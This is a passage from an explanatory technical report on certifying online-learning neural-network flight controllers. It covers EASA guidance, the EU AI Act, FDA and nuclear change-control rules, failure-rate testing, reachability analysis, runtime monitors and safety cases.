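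The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024). It calls learning offline if the model is frozen at the end of development, and online if the model's parameters keep changing in operation. The assurance process in the paper suits offline learning. It runs from data collection through training to verification of the trained model, and EASA recommends strict version control so that only tested and approved models enter service. The F-15 controller had new weights every 0.0125 seconds, too often for each version to be tested and approved before use.

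EASA also restricts machine learning according to how serious a software failure could be. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. A primary flight controller would normally be at level A, so even a network with frozen weights would not qualify yet.

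EASA's definitions of stability differ from the one used in a Lyapunov proof. EASA calls a model stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, and a learning algorithm stable if small changes in the training data barely alter the resulting model. UUB establishes neither property. In the two-weight plant, for example, a disturbance within the permitted limit could move the learned weights from 3 and 2 to −17 and 22.

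EASA's "operational design domain", the range of conditions for which the developer designed the model, is much closer to the proofs' approximation domain. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that seem to be inside the domain only because the developer left out a relevant parameter. An example would be data recorded at an ordinary airspeed with ice on the wing.

In November 2025 EASA proposed a first set of rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or collaborate with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the rules to each field of aviation.

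In June 2026, EASA released for comment a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). The announcement does not mention learning in operation. Reinforcement learning does not require it, because a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it.

For a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) drew up questions that a regulator might ask an applicant. Several concern the period after deployment, including how the applicant detects data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour. These questions suit a learning controller well, but they don't address how much its weights may change before it needs approval again.

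### Changes agreed in advance

For high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter service, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The outputs of every feedback controller that learns online influence its later inputs, because its commands determine the states from which it learns. The two-weight controller held x at 1, so it never received the data that would have corrected its weights.

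Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system must pass before sale. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider of a learning controller cannot list the controller's future weights, but can document the update law, the permitted learning rates and a region that the weights never leave. Projection suits this better than leakage because it lets the designer choose the region. The Act does not specify whether a region of weights is precise enough to count as a pre-determined change.

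The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these rules to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for safety components of products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

For aircraft, the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. The requirements include Article 15 but not Article 43, so Article 43's exemption for pre-determined changes does not automatically carry over to aviation.

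US medical-device law has a similar tool, the predetermined change control plan. In guidance completed in December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan may include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between patients, but a protocol for validating modifications suits a monthly update better than a controller weight that changes many times a second.

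A manufacturer can also present adaptation as part of the device's original function. In 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin-dosing system that starts from the patient's body weight and keeps adapting its doses. In its main trial, 219 people used it for 13 weeks, or about 55 patient-years. If a particular harm never occurs in a trial of that size, its true rate could still be up to six per million hours, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 6,000 times the rate that aviation authorities accept for catastrophic failures. The comparison is a little unfair, since diabetes is dangerous without a pump too, but it shows how much the required evidence varies between sectors.

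Nuclear regulators make the plant's operator responsible for controlling changes to the plant. In the United States, an operator may change plant equipment without prior approval only if the change passes a list of tests. One test is that the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction important to safety. British site licences require operators to control any modification that may affect safety.

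Retuning γ would clearly be a modification under such rules. If every weight update also counted as a modification, the controller could never run, so the operator would have to get the update law and its limits accepted as part of the plant's design. Specific guidance is at an early stage. The UK regulator's website hosts a report by the consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026).

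### Who answers for a changed learning rate?

| Sector | γ stays within the approved limits | γ goes outside them |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | The designer and the maintainer are accountable. | The change creates a new version, which needs safety assurance again. |
| EU AI Act | The provider answers for the design, and the deployer for following the instructions. | A deployer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's obligations. |
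| US medical devices | The manufacturer answers, under its authorised plan. | The manufacturer may need a new authorisation. Anyone else who significantly changes the device's performance or safety specifications may count as a remanufacturer. |
| Nuclear power | The licensed operator answers. | The licensed operator answers, and may need the regulator's approval first. |

The FAA insists that developers treat AI as a tool, because calling it a "co-pilot" makes it unclear who is responsible. In all four sectors, the division of responsibility works only if the developer has written down limits for the learning rate γ. Without them, a deployer who doubles γ on site cannot tell whether the change is routine tuning or a new design.

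### Testing for one failure in a billion

According to Jacklin, certifiers often want a failure rate below one in a billion from a system without redundancy. In aviation guidance, the rate is per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it, using failure-free operation alone, would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Simulation is faster, and DO-178 allows credit for it if the simulation's fidelity is high enough. Jacklin describes the general practice as running every combination of selected parameter values. Three parameters with five values each require 125 runs (Jacklin gives 243), and ten parameters require almost ten million. For the F-15 networks, trying five starting values for each of the 23 weights would take about 10¹⁶ runs.

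Random sampling avoids this growth but can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose the push in the running example is normally distributed across plants, with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.3. The safety limit is |x| ≤ 0.4 and the disturbance stays at 0.2. From rest, the error peaks at 0.088 × (push + 0.2), so a plant breaks the limit if its push exceeds 4.35, which happens in about three plants per million. A tester who runs 100,000 random simulations has about a one in four chance of seeing a failure.

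Guided search deliberately looks for conditions that make the system fail. RASCLE, a tool from NASA's Langley Research Center, follows the direction in which stability deteriorates fastest. In this example, such a search would find the failure within a few runs, because each extra unit of push raises the peak by the same amount. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center limited the number of combinations to simulate, then used machine learning to group the results and identify the critical parameter ranges. Jacklin also describes methods that measure how far the parameters can move from their expected values before the system fails. In this example, that margin is 1.35 units of push.

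A search for failures that finds none is weak evidence of safety. In the plant with the hidden push of 20(x − 1) beyond x = 1, the search has no gradient to follow toward the danger as long as every run stays below 1. Nguyen notes that simulations may reveal problems but can never prove that there are none.

A guided search also doesn't give a failure rate. To calculate one, the tester needs to know how the push is distributed, and small errors in that distribution change the result greatly. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.3, failures are about a thousand times as common. To claim a risk of one in a billion per plant, the tester would have to show that the standard deviation is below 0.23 and that the push still follows a bell curve six standard deviations from the mean.

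The fidelity of the simulation matters as much. When the simulation uses the program that updates 50 times a second instead of the continuous equations, the plant breaks the limit at a push of only 3.74. With the original standard deviation of 0.3, about seven plants per thousand then break the limit, instead of three per million.

Statistical tests can also cover starting states that a proof does not. For the plant with the hidden push, the level-set argument guaranteed that x stays within 1 from starts up to 0.87, but the true upper limit is about 0.95. Suppose a tester simulates 3,000 random starts between −0.94 and 0.94 and none of them leaves the domain. The tester then has 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the starts in that region are unsafe. Because this is a share of the region rather than of flights, a recurring fault could still put the plant in the unsafe part every time.

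### Calculating every reachable state

Reachability analysis calculates every state the plant can reach from a set of starting states under every permitted disturbance, instead of testing samples. The result is exact for the running example because the example is linear. From rest, x stays within 0.4 for any push up to 4.35, however the disturbance varies within ±0.2. The Lyapunov level set certified the same limit only for pushes up to about 3.7.

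Computing the reachable set is difficult because the weights are part of the state, which adds many variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the running example and more than 10¹²⁰ for a controller with 60 weights. Practical methods therefore enclose the reachable set in simpler shapes, which can include states that the plant never reaches. Any error in the plant model also carries over into the analysis.

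Verification is hard even for networks that do not learn in operation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews verification methods for aircraft collision avoidance. The Reluplex solver proved ten properties of early networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison found no tool that was both complete and scalable.

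Their design avoids the problem by checking the network against a table of correct answers at every point of a grid of states. In the best configurations, the network is right for at least 97% of the points, and a small stored table supplies the answers for the rest. The combined system is therefore correct at every grid point, but the check does not cover the states in between. This approach does not work for a learning controller, because nobody has a table of correct commands for an unknown plant, and a single weight update would invalidate the check.

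### Monitoring the network's health

A monitor gathers evidence while the controller runs. A Bayesian monitor, such as NASA's Confidence Tool, starts with a range of plausible weights and narrows it as data arrive.

In the two-weight plant, suppose each weight initially has a standard deviation of 5. After a long time at x = 1, a Bayesian calculation would show almost no uncertainty about the push there, but a standard deviation of about 7 for the push at x = −1. This warning is useful because the network's prediction at x = −1 is wrong by about 3, and the tracking error does not reveal it. But the calculation assumes that the network has the right form. For the plant with the hidden push, a one-weight network would seem just as reliable at x = 1.5 as inside the domain, although its prediction there would be wrong by 10.

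Engineers can also measure a stability margin in flight. A method developed for NASA's X-38 crew return vehicle adds small oscillations to the elevator and rudder commands and calculates the margin from the response. The results compared well with simulation, and Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers. The method would supply a margin that Lyapunov theory does not provide, but only for the controller's weights and operating point at the time of measurement.

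Nguyen says the challenge with monitors is knowing what to monitor and how to draw meaningful conclusions from it. For monitors that hand control to a backup, the FAA also asks whether the designer built the monitor's model correctly, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why a backup that guarantees safety isn't the primary system. In the running example, the backup isn't the primary system because its steady error was about five times the learning controller's.

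### The theorem in a safety case

A safety case is a document that identifies a system's hazards and explains how its operators control them. European nuclear plants and Australian offshore facilities have used safety cases. Jacklin suggests adding one to the DO-178 evidence for adaptive controllers. He concedes that following every best practice may not prove a system safe, but notes that software can meet DO-178 and still be unsafe.

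In a safety case, the UUB theorem is a conditional step. Other evidence has to show that its assumptions hold and connect the bound to the physical hazard. For the running example with a limit of 0.4, a starting weight of 3 and leakage towards 3, the argument could run as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The push is between 0 and 6. | Measurements on similar plants, and an alarm on the learned weight |
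| The error then never exceeds 0.4. | The Lyapunov level set, which covers pushes within 3.7 of the starting weight |
| The installed program behaves like the equations. | Simulation with the real update order and measured delays |
| The reference keeps the plant at least 0.4 from any hazard. | Analysis of the permitted commands |
| The plant survives if one of these claims is false. | Tests of the monitor and backup |

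Each additional weight makes the second and third claims harder to support. Nguyen recommends using as few adaptive parameters as possible and fixing the starting weights in advance.

Failure rates apply to the theorem's assumptions rather than to the theorem. If one assumption fails once in 10,000 hours, then to keep losses to one in a billion hours, the monitor and backup together may fail in at most one of every 100,000 such events. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 simulated failures of the assumption without a loss, which is far more practical than three billion flight hours. The simulated failures have to resemble real ones, and the monitor and backup must not share the learning controller's weaknesses. If all three read the same sensor, for example, a constant bias in that sensor can make them all fail at once.
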